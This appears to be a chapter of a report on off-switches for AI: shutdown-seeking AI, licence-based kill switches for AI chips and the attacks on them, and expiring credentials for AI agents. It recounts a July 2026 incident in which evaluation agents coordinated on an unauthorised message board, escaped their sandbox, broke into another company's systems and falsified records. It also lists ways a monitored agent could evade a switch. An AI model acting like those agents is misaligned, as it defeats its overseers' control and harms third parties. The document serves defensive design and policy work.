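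Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and doesn't claim the method is foolproof. The AI might delay its shutdown while it made major changes to the world, or create other AI systems to make sure it stayed off. Training might also give it a different goal from the one its developers intended. After each shutdown, the developers would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox a little and try again, until they had a dangerous AI that couldn't reach the button.

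If the method worked for years, people might come to depend on the AI, and then it might one day find a way to switch itself off. To avoid this, Conitzer suggests using puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves.

Threatening to switch off an AI whose goal is to be shut down would give a blackmailer no leverage, though he could threaten to keep it running. A dead man's switch would also be awkward to use, because if the AI could stop its own heartbeats, it could shut itself down, and even a weak model would probably do so. The company would have to take the heartbeats from a part of the machine that the model couldn't control. With a lease, stopping the heartbeats might not be enough, but the model could get the same result by behaving so badly that the overseer refused to renew the lease.

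## AI chips that stop without fresh permission

To wind a timer or cut a cable, the overseer has to know where the monitored system is. AI chips are small and valuable, and smugglers have taken many of them to countries where the United States bans their sale. A company that finds a thousand of its chips missing can't cut their power, because it doesn't know where they are. It could try to send them an order to shut down, but the new owner may keep them offline in a metal-lined room that blocks radio signals. Petrie (2025) concludes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to such a chip, so its permission to run has to expire by itself.

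This idea is called *offline licensing*, and the "operating license" from the Center for a New American Security was an early version. A thief has to repeatedly obtain a message from somebody who may know that the chips are stolen, instead of having to block one.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into three parts: a licence that permits a certain amount of work, a meter on the chip that measures the work, and a mechanism that stops or slows the chip when the licence runs out. The meter might count clock cycles, energy or data moved to memory, for example. Intel already sells a similar system, On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock extra features of a processor. A government that wanted to train a banned AI model might spend a large sum on breaking the lock, because it would have more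 to gain than Intel's customers, who can get only a few extra features by cheating.

### A first version in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that might work on chips already sold. The manufacturer would add it through a firmware update. A regulator would sign each licence, a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

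The chip checks the signature and its own identity number, and it accepts only a licence number higher than any it has used. It then records the number, counts down the cycles and halts at zero unless it has another licence.

Petrie estimated that a robust version would take about six months to develop. Nvidia's public documents suggested that its H100, a leading AI chip at the time, had the necessary security features. But the design has several weaknesses:

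- **One lock.** An attacker who physically disables the meter or the halting mechanism has unlocked the chip.
- **Old firmware.** If the manufacturer ever signs a version with a flaw, chips that nobody has updated since can go on using it.
- **Little memory.** The chip needs permanent memory to record used licences, and it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. With 100 bits, one for each licence, a chip with a five-year life could have a new licence only every 18 days.
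- **Stockpiling.** An owner who has saved ten weekly licences can run the chip for ten weeks after the regulator stops issuing them. The regulator could demand proof that the owner has used the old licences before it issues more.

Petrie also mentioned an alternative for chips without secure memory, in which the chip sends the regulator a random number and waits for a signed reply. The 2025 design builds on this.

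### Thousands of locks on one chip

In the embedded design, each chip contains thousands of small circuits called *security blocks*. Every block is a separate dead man's switch with its own allowance:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the *authoriser*, the body that grants permission.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
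4. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one.
5. At zero, the block halts the part of the chip that it controls.

A toy block whose licences are worth 100 operations would work like this:

| Event | Allowance afterwards |
|---|---|
| Power comes on | 0 |
| First licence arrives | 100 |
| Block performs 60 operations | 40 |
| Second licence arrives | 140 |
| Block performs 140 operations | 0, and the block halts |

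A real block might perform a billion operations a second, so a day's licence would have to be worth about 86 trillion.

The block has to control something the chip can't work without. Petrie's simplest example is a junction that sends data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If thousands of these junctions stop, the chip's calculations go wrong. The transistors that check the licence sit beside those that direct the data, so anyone who cuts out the licence check risks breaking the junction.

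A small controller on the chip collects the nonces and distributes the licences. Like the firmware in CIDER, it does not have to be trusted.

The allowance is set as an amount of work, whereas CIDER's tickets grant a number of seconds. This avoids the problem of a slow clock, but the authoriser doesn't know when the chip will stop. A thief who runs a stolen chip for one hour a day can make a one-day allowance last 24 days if he never turns off the power, though he still gets only one day's work from it. The authoriser also has to limit how many licences it signs for each block, or an owner could build up years of allowance in an afternoon.

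The blocks would take up little space. Other engineers have built signature-checking circuits with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that makes 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie acknowledges that fitting them in could still complicate the chip's layout.

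### The chance of a repeated nonce

A thief could reuse an old licence if a block generated a nonce that it or another block had already used. Each nonce has 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Petrie assumes that the authoriser has already signed 36 trillion licences, which is roughly the total for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day for five years. (The paper's footnote gives 1,000 blocks, which would make the total ten times smaller.) Dividing 36 trillion by 3.4 × 10³⁸ gives a chance of about 10⁻²⁵ that a new nonce matches an old licence.

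Even if a block generated a billion nonces a second for a year, the chance of a single match would be about one in 300 million.

However, this requires the nonces to be random. If a fault or an attacker left only 40 of the 128 digits varying, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible nonces. An owner of 1,000 chips who saved every licence for a year would have 7.3 billion, and about one new nonce in 150 would match a saved licence. Petrie suggests mixing the output of several random sources in each block, so that the nonce stays unpredictable as long as one of them works.

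### What 10,000 blocks protect against

Petrie argues that the design reverses the usual rule of computer security, in which the defender has to win every time and the attacker only once. Here the attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the chip. Petrie writes in the paper's introduction that the attacker would have to defeat every block, but in a later section only the majority, presumably because a chip can still be useful when some of its parts don't work.

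The argument is good when the attacker has to deal with the blocks one by one. One way is to edit the circuits with a beam of charged particles. The features on a modern AI chip are smaller than most such tools can resolve, so every edit could break something nearby. The table shows how the risk grows with each edit, assuming that edits succeed or fail independently.

| Chance that one edit does no damage | Chip survives 5,000 edits | Chip survives 10,000 edits |
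|---|---|---|
| 99% | practically never | practically never |
| 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 95% | 90% |

So the number of blocks protects very well against a clumsy attacker but rather little against one who makes a mistake only once in 100,000 edits. The work would also be slow, since 10,000 edits at one minute each would take a week per chip, and a single machine would need about 190 years to unlock 10,000 chips. Petrie mainly aims to stop attacks on that scale by a secret project with about a billion dollars. Such a project could buy more than one machine, but it would have to be fast and very precise.

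The argument fails when the blocks share a flaw. Suppose the circuit that checks signatures wrongly accepts a certain malformed licence. An attacker who discovers this can send that licence to all 10,000 blocks, and then to every other chip of that model. This is a common-cause failure, like the faulty update that disables five watchers on the same night. Adding more identical blocks would not help, because they would have the same flaw.

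Petrie lists the main kinds of attack along with countermeasures. They differ a lot in how much the number of blocks matters.

| Kind of attack | Main countermeasures | Do more identical blocks help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a licence | A new nonce each time | No |
| Sending work through parts of the chip that no block controls | Checking that every path passes through several blocks | Yes, if they cover more paths |
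| Causing errors with a laser or a disturbance in the voltage | Checks at random times, and detectors that reset the allowance | Yes, if the attacker can't hit many at once |
| Editing the circuits | Tiny features, with locks right beside essential parts | Yes |
| Reading secrets from the chip | Storing only public keys, or a different secret in each block | Only if each block has its own secret |
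| Adding a backdoor during design or manufacture | Auditing the design and taking sample chips apart | No, if the backdoor is in the shared design |
| Breaking the signature method | Using several methods, some resistant to quantum computers | No |

### Mixing different kinds of block

Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on the same chip to guard against shared flaws. One kind has no random number generator and instead makes its nonce from the block's identity number and a count of the licences it has used. It records each licence by permanently changing one bit of memory, so about 2,000 bits would be enough for a licence every day for five years. But changing a bit requires a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker may be able to cut off.

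Another kind shares a secret key with the authoriser instead of using public-key cryptography, which a future quantum computer might break. But the chip then contains a secret that somebody could try to read.

A third kind uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits. Each month the block picks 50 positions at random, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions. After 100 licences, an owner who has saved them all knows at most half of the secret bits. Petrie estimates that the owner would then know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which could take 2²⁵ (about 34 million) attempts. With a forced delay of one second between attempts, that many would take about a year.

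That estimate assumes he always has to guess 25 bits. If every wrong guess leads to a new set of positions, he will sometimes get an easy set, and the average time falls to about three weeks. But random positions overlap, so 100 licences would probably reveal only about 39% of the secret. Guessing would then take more than two years.

Mixing the designs helps a great deal if their flaws are independent. Suppose a chip has equal numbers of four kinds of block, and each kind has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker in. A chip with only one kind would have a one in 20 chance of being open to attack. If the attacker needs a majority of the blocks, at least three of the four kinds must have flaws, and the chance of that is about one in 2,000. If the attacker needs all the blocks, the chance is one in 160,000. The benefit would be smaller if the same engineers designed all four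 kinds.

Using several kinds makes a chip more likely to fail for honest owners. If each kind also has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it reject genuine licences, a chip with four kinds has about a 4% chance of not working properly, because one faulty kind is enough to spoil its calculations. This is like the rule that lets any one of five watchers cut the power. Petrie expects chipmakers' existing tests for other components to catch such faults. They would have to be caught before the chips left the factory, because a software update can't correct a circuit.

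### Whoever holds the keys

An attacker who steals the authoriser's private key can sign as many licences as he likes, so he doesn't need to defeat the blocks that use that key. Petrie suggests keeping keys in tamper-resistant hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips are divided into 20 batches, one stolen key unlocks 50,000 of them, though separate keys achieve little if all 20 are in the same vault. Each matching public key is part of the circuit, so the authoriser can't replace it on existing chips, and a thief can use the stolen key's batch until the chips wear out.

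If the signing key is destroyed, no one can sign new licences, and every chip in the batch stops permanently when its allowance runs out. Keeping backup copies in several places prevents this, but each copy can also be stolen, which was the problem with giving the journalist's key to three lawyers.

A quorum of authorisers reduces both risks. In the firmware paper, Petrie suggested that a licence might need signatures from two thirds of the approved regulators, which would be four out of six. If each of the six independently had a 1% chance per year of having its key stolen, the chance of four being stolen in the same year would be about one in seven million. However, any three regulators could stop all the chips by refusing to sign. Chipmakers could deliver the licences, but Petrie would rather not let them decide who gets one, because they might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity.

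The chips also have to keep working when the connection to the authoriser fails. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links as a fallback, or even couriers carrying the nonces and licences on storage devices. If owners renew a seven-day licence every day, an outage of five days has no effect. But a chip can also keep working for up to a week after an unauthorised party takes control of it. A shutdown that takes up to a week can interrupt a training run that lasts months, but it is far too slow to stop a model that can copy itself to another building in 13 minutes.

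If the copy were running on stolen chips, their permission would run out. But if it had hijacked a cloud provider's chips, the provider would keep renewing their licences without knowing about the copy. Petrie thinks later versions could grant permission only for particular models, which might solve this, but he doesn't work out how.

Some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons, and their owners may not want to send out nonces, because stolen data could be disguised as these random-looking numbers. Ten thousand nonces take up only 160 kilobytes, and a chip that sent stolen data in their place would soon halt for lack of usable licences. The leak would therefore be small, but a cautious owner might still refuse.

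### From paper to data centres

The embedded off-switch is a design on paper. Petrie gives estimates, not measurements from a working chip, and nobody appears to have published results from a built version by December 2026. O'Gara and colleagues called research on licensing for AI chips "nascent" in 2025. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) included offline licensing in a plan for pausing large AI training runs worldwide, but conceded that some of the hardware mechanisms were not ready.

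Even if a chipmaker started adding blocks now, existing chips would not have them. In 2024 Petrie expected a secure hardware version to take two to four years. He also cited an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, after three years the world would have about 12 times as much unlocked computing power as it has today.

The same growth would help once every new chip had the blocks. If total computing power kept doubling every ten months, half of it would come from chips with the blocks after ten months and seven eighths after 30. Chips without the blocks would still exist, though, and would be the obvious ones to smuggle. This is a strong reason to begin with firmware, which could cover some existing chips. Petrie proposed using the same licences for both versions so that regulators would not have to start again.

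### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia, the company best placed to build the blocks, opposes the idea. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported in August that Nvidia had rejected calls for kill switches in exported chips. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that the switches would help hackers and create single points of failure. It compares them to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake.

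The post also mentions the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. It gave the government a way to read users' messages, and researchers found serious flaws in it.

Some of these objections are weaker when applied to Petrie's design. Nvidia objects to controls that work without the owner's knowledge, whereas a licence scheme could be public and would involve the owner in every renewal. A stolen licence key is also less dangerous than a stolen Clipper key, because it lets the thief run chips but not read anyone's data.

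The point about single failures is harder to answer. Spreading 10,000 blocks across a chip doesn't distribute the authoriser. If hackers kept the authoriser offline for longer than the licences lasted, they could stop every chip that depended on it, and a quorum helps only if they can't attack enough of its members at once. Nvidia says its processors run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. A regulator could exempt these and require blocks only in the chips used for large-scale AI, which O'Gara and colleagues put at less than 0.00025% of all chips made as of 2023. But a hospital may also rely on an AI model in a data centre, and that model would stop too.

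O'Gara and colleagues add that regulators with too much power over chips could hold back legitimate business or restrict people's freedom. The authoriser could make the same threats as anyone else who can withhold a lease, but on a much larger scale.

A real kill switch under American control would presumably also drive some of Nvidia's customers to other manufacturers, since even a rumour of one has caused trouble. China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged remote kill switch in the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that the switch existed. Petrie counters that a chip with a reliable lock might be safe enough to sell to customers who can't legally buy one now.

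### What Congress may require

The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, is the closest US law has come to this subject. As introduced in May 2025, it would have required tracking technology and left open the possibility of remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The current version focuses on finding chips and would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

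*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and periodic inspections could satisfy it. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move chips before an expected inspection. The bill also limits the requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, which would seem to rule out a security block that nobody has built.

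The chip industry resisted even tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the bill's demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

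On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has announced no penalties for companies that don't comply. Nvidia describes the program on the customer's machines as read-only, so it can report on a chip but can't switch it off.

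A chip can also help prove where it is by answering a nonce from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signed answer arrives over fibre within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the nonce, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggled chip in a shielded room wouldn't answer. Under the tracking bill, the missing answer could start an investigation, but the chip would keep working in the meantime.

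## Switches for deployed AI agents

A chip licence that lasts for days expires too slowly to stop an AI agent, a program that uses a model to run code, send email or spend money with little supervision. But an agent also needs passwords and digital keys, called *credentials*, to get into other systems, and these can expire within minutes. A switch could stop renewing them when an expected signal goes missing. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of whether any signal goes missing when agents get out of control.

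### Did anything go silent in July 2026?

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

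The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the technical report that OpenAI published with it, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used a message board and the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw an agent doing it |
| 27 June | Agents probed OpenAI's research network | An alert about unusual activity |
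| 4 July | Heavy use by agents put a shared software service out of action | An alert the next day |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and built a new message board | Nobody noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face's software flagged a pattern of odd events |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, without knowing whose agents were responsible | |
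| 19 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert about unusual use of credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | Its investigation of that alert |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | |

A switch triggered by missing heartbeats would not have fired, because the agents never stopped sending messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and alerts about unusual activity exposed them.

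The shared service did go silent on 4 July, a week before the attack. A switch connected to it could have stopped the evaluations, but OpenAI's staff did much the same by hand. They took the service offline on 5 July, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The stop worked, but the decision to resume the evaluations on 7 July was a mistake. A day later, the agents had a new message board. The leaders of the response hadn't known about the old one, although another team had seen an agent using one in May.

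OpenAI had software that monitored the reasoning of many of its models, but it didn't run on these evaluations, and nobody was waiting for its reports. If the agents' credentials had depended on regular reports from that monitor, the evaluations could not have started without it.

They might not have got far if the monitor had been on. OpenAI estimates, from replaying the incident afterwards, that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company also used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

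The July agents also ran with fewer safeguards than the agents customers use. In later tests by OpenAI, adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the company's systems. The incident is therefore better evidence of what a switch can miss than of how often deployed agents will misbehave.

### A design with ten-minute credentials

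The following design is an invented illustration. Suppose an online shop has 200 agents that answer customers' emails, pay refunds and order supplies. It works like this:

1. Every action passes through a *gateway*, a separate computer that checks the agent's credentials and keeps a record that the agent can't edit.
2. A monitor on another computer reads this record and sends a signed report every minute.
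3. A third computer, the *issuer*, renews every agent's credentials once a minute, so that they always have about ten minutes left. It does this only if the latest report is less than two minutes old and shows no problem. If a report does show a problem, the gateway cancels the credentials at once.
4. The issuer forwards each report to three outside watchers. If any one of them receives nothing for three minutes, it phones the engineer on duty, and then her deputy if she doesn't answer.

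Suppose the last report arrives at 12:00. The issuer renews the credentials for the last time between 12:01 and 12:02, the engineer's phone rings at 12:03, and the agents lose access between 12:11 and 12:12. She has about eight minutes to fix an ordinary fault before any agent stops. A needless call does little harm, so one watcher can phone her without the kind of vote described earlier for cutting the power.

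The monitor reads the gateway's record because the agents' own records may be unreliable. About 7% of the ag

 records from July that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsifications by the agents.

| Event | What happens to the agents | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor crashes | They lose access within 12 minutes | The engineer, after three minutes |
| A digger cuts the shop's outside connection | They keep their credentials but can't reach customers | The engineer, after three minutes |
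| A cloud provider that hosts everything fails | They stop immediately | Nobody, if it also hosts the watchers |
| The agents misbehave while reports continue | They carry on | Nobody, until a person notices |
| A copy of an agent runs elsewhere | The shop's own agents carry on | Nobody, unless the copy tries to use the gateway |

A monitor crash is an ordinary false trigger. If the monitor fails for an hour once a month, the agents are off for about 49 minutes each time, or roughly ten hours a year, which a shop can tolerate. The engineer must be able to restart the monitor but not sign reports in its place, because otherwise she could restart the agents unmonitored.

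The effect of a **network cut** depends on where it happens. If it separates the monitor from the issuer, healthy agents stop. If it separates the shop from the outside, the monitor and issuer can still communicate, so the credentials stay valid. That is harmless while the agents are cut off too, but agents with a second connection can keep working when the outside watchers can't see the reports. The shop could make the agents stop in this case as well by requiring the issuer to hear from at least one watcher before each renewal, but this would also cause more false triggers.

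If a cloud outage takes down the agents, the issuer and all three watchers, no watcher can phone the engineer, so at least one should use a different provider. If the outage lasts more than ten minutes, every credential also expires, which is useful because no agent can then resume work until the monitor is running again.

**Misbehaviour while the reports continue** is the case closest to what happened in July. Suppose the agents start refunding people who never bought anything, and the monitor doesn't recognise this as a problem. Every report arrives on time, so the switch doesn't trigger. The shop can still limit the damage, for example by having the refund system pay no more than $5,000 an hour without a person's approval. If nobody checked between 6 p.m. on Friday and 6 a.m. on Monday, the loss would be at most $300,000. The Hugging Face attack also ran over a weekend, and the company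 has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day.

**A copy running elsewhere** is out of the switch's reach. Short-lived credentials still help a bit, because any that the copy took with it expire within ten minutes, provided the issuer renews them only for known machines. But the copy may find other credentials. The July agents got into Hugging Face partly with credentials that its users had accidentally left in public view, and only Hugging Face, not OpenAI, could cancel those.

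### Whom to tell and what they can do

When an AI agent goes silent, the engineer who gets the alert may not know whether the cause is an accident or deliberate resistance. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the two call for different responses. For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic *circuit-breakers* that are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices crash. For an AI system that works to undermine human control, he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps, each of which someone must authorise.

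The shop's expiring credentials are a circuit-breaker in this sense. They can cut off access before anyone knows the cause of a problem, and people can then decide whether to do more. Gruetzemacher writes about catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible, so a shop would need only his mildest measures. The July incident doesn't fit neatly into either of his categories, because the agents' cooperation was an accident of training, but they also worked to get round controls.

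He also separates *containment*, which stops the system from acting, from *neutralisation*, which removes the threat. Lifting containment before neutralising the threat restores the conditions that caused the trouble. The restart on 7 July is a small example. OpenAI had closed some of the agents' routes and wiped their message board by rebuilding the shared service, but the same kind of agents then went back to the same kind of tasks. Many of those tasks were impossible, which was one of the main reasons the agents had looked for ways to cheat.

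For the shop, the list of people to notify might look like this:

| Who | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty | After three minutes of silence | Check the monitor and cancel the credentials early if outgoing traffic looks odd |
| Head of security | If the engineer can't explain the silence | Keep the agents off, save the records and decide when to restart |
| Cloud provider | If agents may be getting round the gateway | Disconnect their machines without wiping them |
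| Other companies | As soon as agents may have entered their systems | Cancel stolen credentials and search their own records |
| Government agency | If the harm is serious or could spread | Warn others and coordinate the response |

Other companies probably belong higher on the list than most firms would put them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. The two companies realised only then that they were probably investigating the same attack.

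The people on the list also need tools that still work during an emergency. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. A shop that relies on its agents to investigate problems would be worse off, since the switch would have just stopped those agents.

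A scale of warning levels could help people decide how far to go. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose one for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They list seven warning signs:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal other than the intended one
- gradual drift in behaviour

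Their scale runs from 0, meaning no signs anywhere, to 5, meaning controls no longer work and harm is widespread. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes cases where three or more signs appear together or measurable harm has occurred.

The July incident seems to fit both level 1, because it began in a controlled test, and level 4, because the agents acquired access without permission, falsified records and damaged another company's security. A company that used the scale to decide whom to phone would have to decide in advance how to classify such incidents. The sensible rule is probably to classify them by where the effects appear rather than where the agents were meant to operate.

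### What governments ask for

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises that organisations using AI agents should keep an emergency shutdown so they can "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that this advice, published on 20 August 2026 after several incidents, is interim and that formal guidance will replace it.

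Earlier NCSC guidance, which CyberMaterial describes, comes closer to the design above. It recommends temporary credentials that the organisation can cancel when a task is finished. It also advises organisations to decide, before using an agent, who monitors it, who approves its access and who has the authority to shut it down. That advice addresses the mostly legal gaps that Oren Perez found in his study of AI incidents.

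The most detailed plan in the United States is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary of homeland security to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore keep a service off for a week before the company's request was decided, although the company could also go to court.

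Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried on 16 September to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected.

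WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two related bills. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes another, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make developers report safety incidents.

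| Measure | Who decides to stop a system | Must it stop automatically? | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC advice | The organisation using the agent | No | Interim advice, August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security | No | Introduced, July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | No | Fast passage blocked, September 2026 |
| Frontier Act | The commerce secretary | No | Introduced, July 2026 |

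All four call for the ability to stop a system, but rely on a person to notice the danger and decide when to act. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to a staged response, since the secretary would have to consider rules for slowing a model down or switching off some of its abilities before shutting it down. But those measures would apply only if there was evidence of a credible risk, and silence alone might not count as evidence.

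A law could require that an agent above a certain level of ability lose its access whenever its monitoring stopped. This would be easier to check than most safety rules, because an inspector could turn off the monitor and measure how long the agent kept its access.

### Stopping automatically or waiting for a person

The July incident is a good reason not to leave every stop to people. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had an alert and had traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that it didn't need to stop. They presumably had sensible reasons, since strange behaviour is common in a test where agents are asked to break into things. But people who see strange behaviour every day are likely to let some dangerous behaviour continue.

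People can also be too slow. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that at the most serious levels there may not be enough time to contain a problem after detecting it. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI's new rule gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

Stopping systems that people depend on can also cause harm. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar worry about businesses that would lose a model they rely on. The Kill Switch Act would require the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But an earlier version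 may share the fault that caused the stop, so a backup from another company or a plain program would be safer.

This objection is strong against large automatic shutdowns and much weaker against small ones. Losing refund agents for ten hours a year is a nuisance, but losing prescription checks for that long could kill somebody, unless pharmacists can take over or the software has a simpler mode that works without the agent. Gruetzemacher considers an extreme case, shutting down power grids to contain a hostile AI, which would threaten everyone on life support. No timer should be able to trigger a shutdown like that. He argues that preparing food supplies and backup power would also make leaders more willing to order a severe shutdown if they had to.

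An organisation can sort its agents by what happens when they stop. If an expected signal doesn't arrive, the switch can automatically stop an agent that only saves people time. Agents that people's safety depends on need a tested fallback before they can be stopped this way. Until they have one, a missing signal should alert someone to respond immediately.

### What carries on after the stop

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel what it has already started. If one of the shop's agents has ordered 500 chairs, the supplier will deliver them even if the agent has lost access. Some of the July agents set up devices that sent information to the message board after their own runs had ended. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of an internal service.

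Ending the runs did help, though. Many had finished by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, which the researchers attribute partly to the runs ending and partly to the attack not producing anything useful for cheating on the test. This is some evidence that agents with a limited lifespan do less harm even when nobody has noticed them, as long as later agents can't continue their work.

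The shop could have its gateway hold every payment, purchase and deletion for 15 minutes. Anything an agent ordered after the last good report at 12:00 would then still be waiting when its credentials ran out at 12:12, and the gateway could freeze the waiting orders until somebody had looked at them. Customers would hardly notice a refund that came 15 minutes late. The delay would be useless for an agent that trades shares, and it would not stop emails or other messages that the gateway sends immediately.

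### Practising a stand-down

The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises in which participants talked through an imagined loss of control. The exercises showed that people knew too little about what such an incident would involve. A *stand-down drill* goes further because staff actually stop the agents and work without them for a while.

The shop could hold back the monitor's reports one Tuesday morning and time the response. Somebody should answer the phone at three minutes, and every agent should lose access within 12 minutes. The drill would also show whether the staff can still pay refunds themselves, since they may have forgotten how after a year of leaving it to agents.

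After a shutdown, operators should look for anything still running. OpenAI began containing its agents on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reports that everything using that family of models was off. On 29 July it found another version, with little traffic, and shut that down too. If OpenAI took nine days to find the last one on its own machines, a company with agents from several suppliers may not know how many it has. A simple check is to compare the number of credentials renewed each minute with the number of agents on the approved list. If the issuer renews 203 and the list has 200, three agents need explaining.

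Teams also need to practise restarting a run. OpenAI is now setting clearer rules for who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In a drill, the organisers could give one team bad news about the agents, such as the discovery of a message board that shouldn't exist, and see whether it reaches the person who approves the restart before she signs off.
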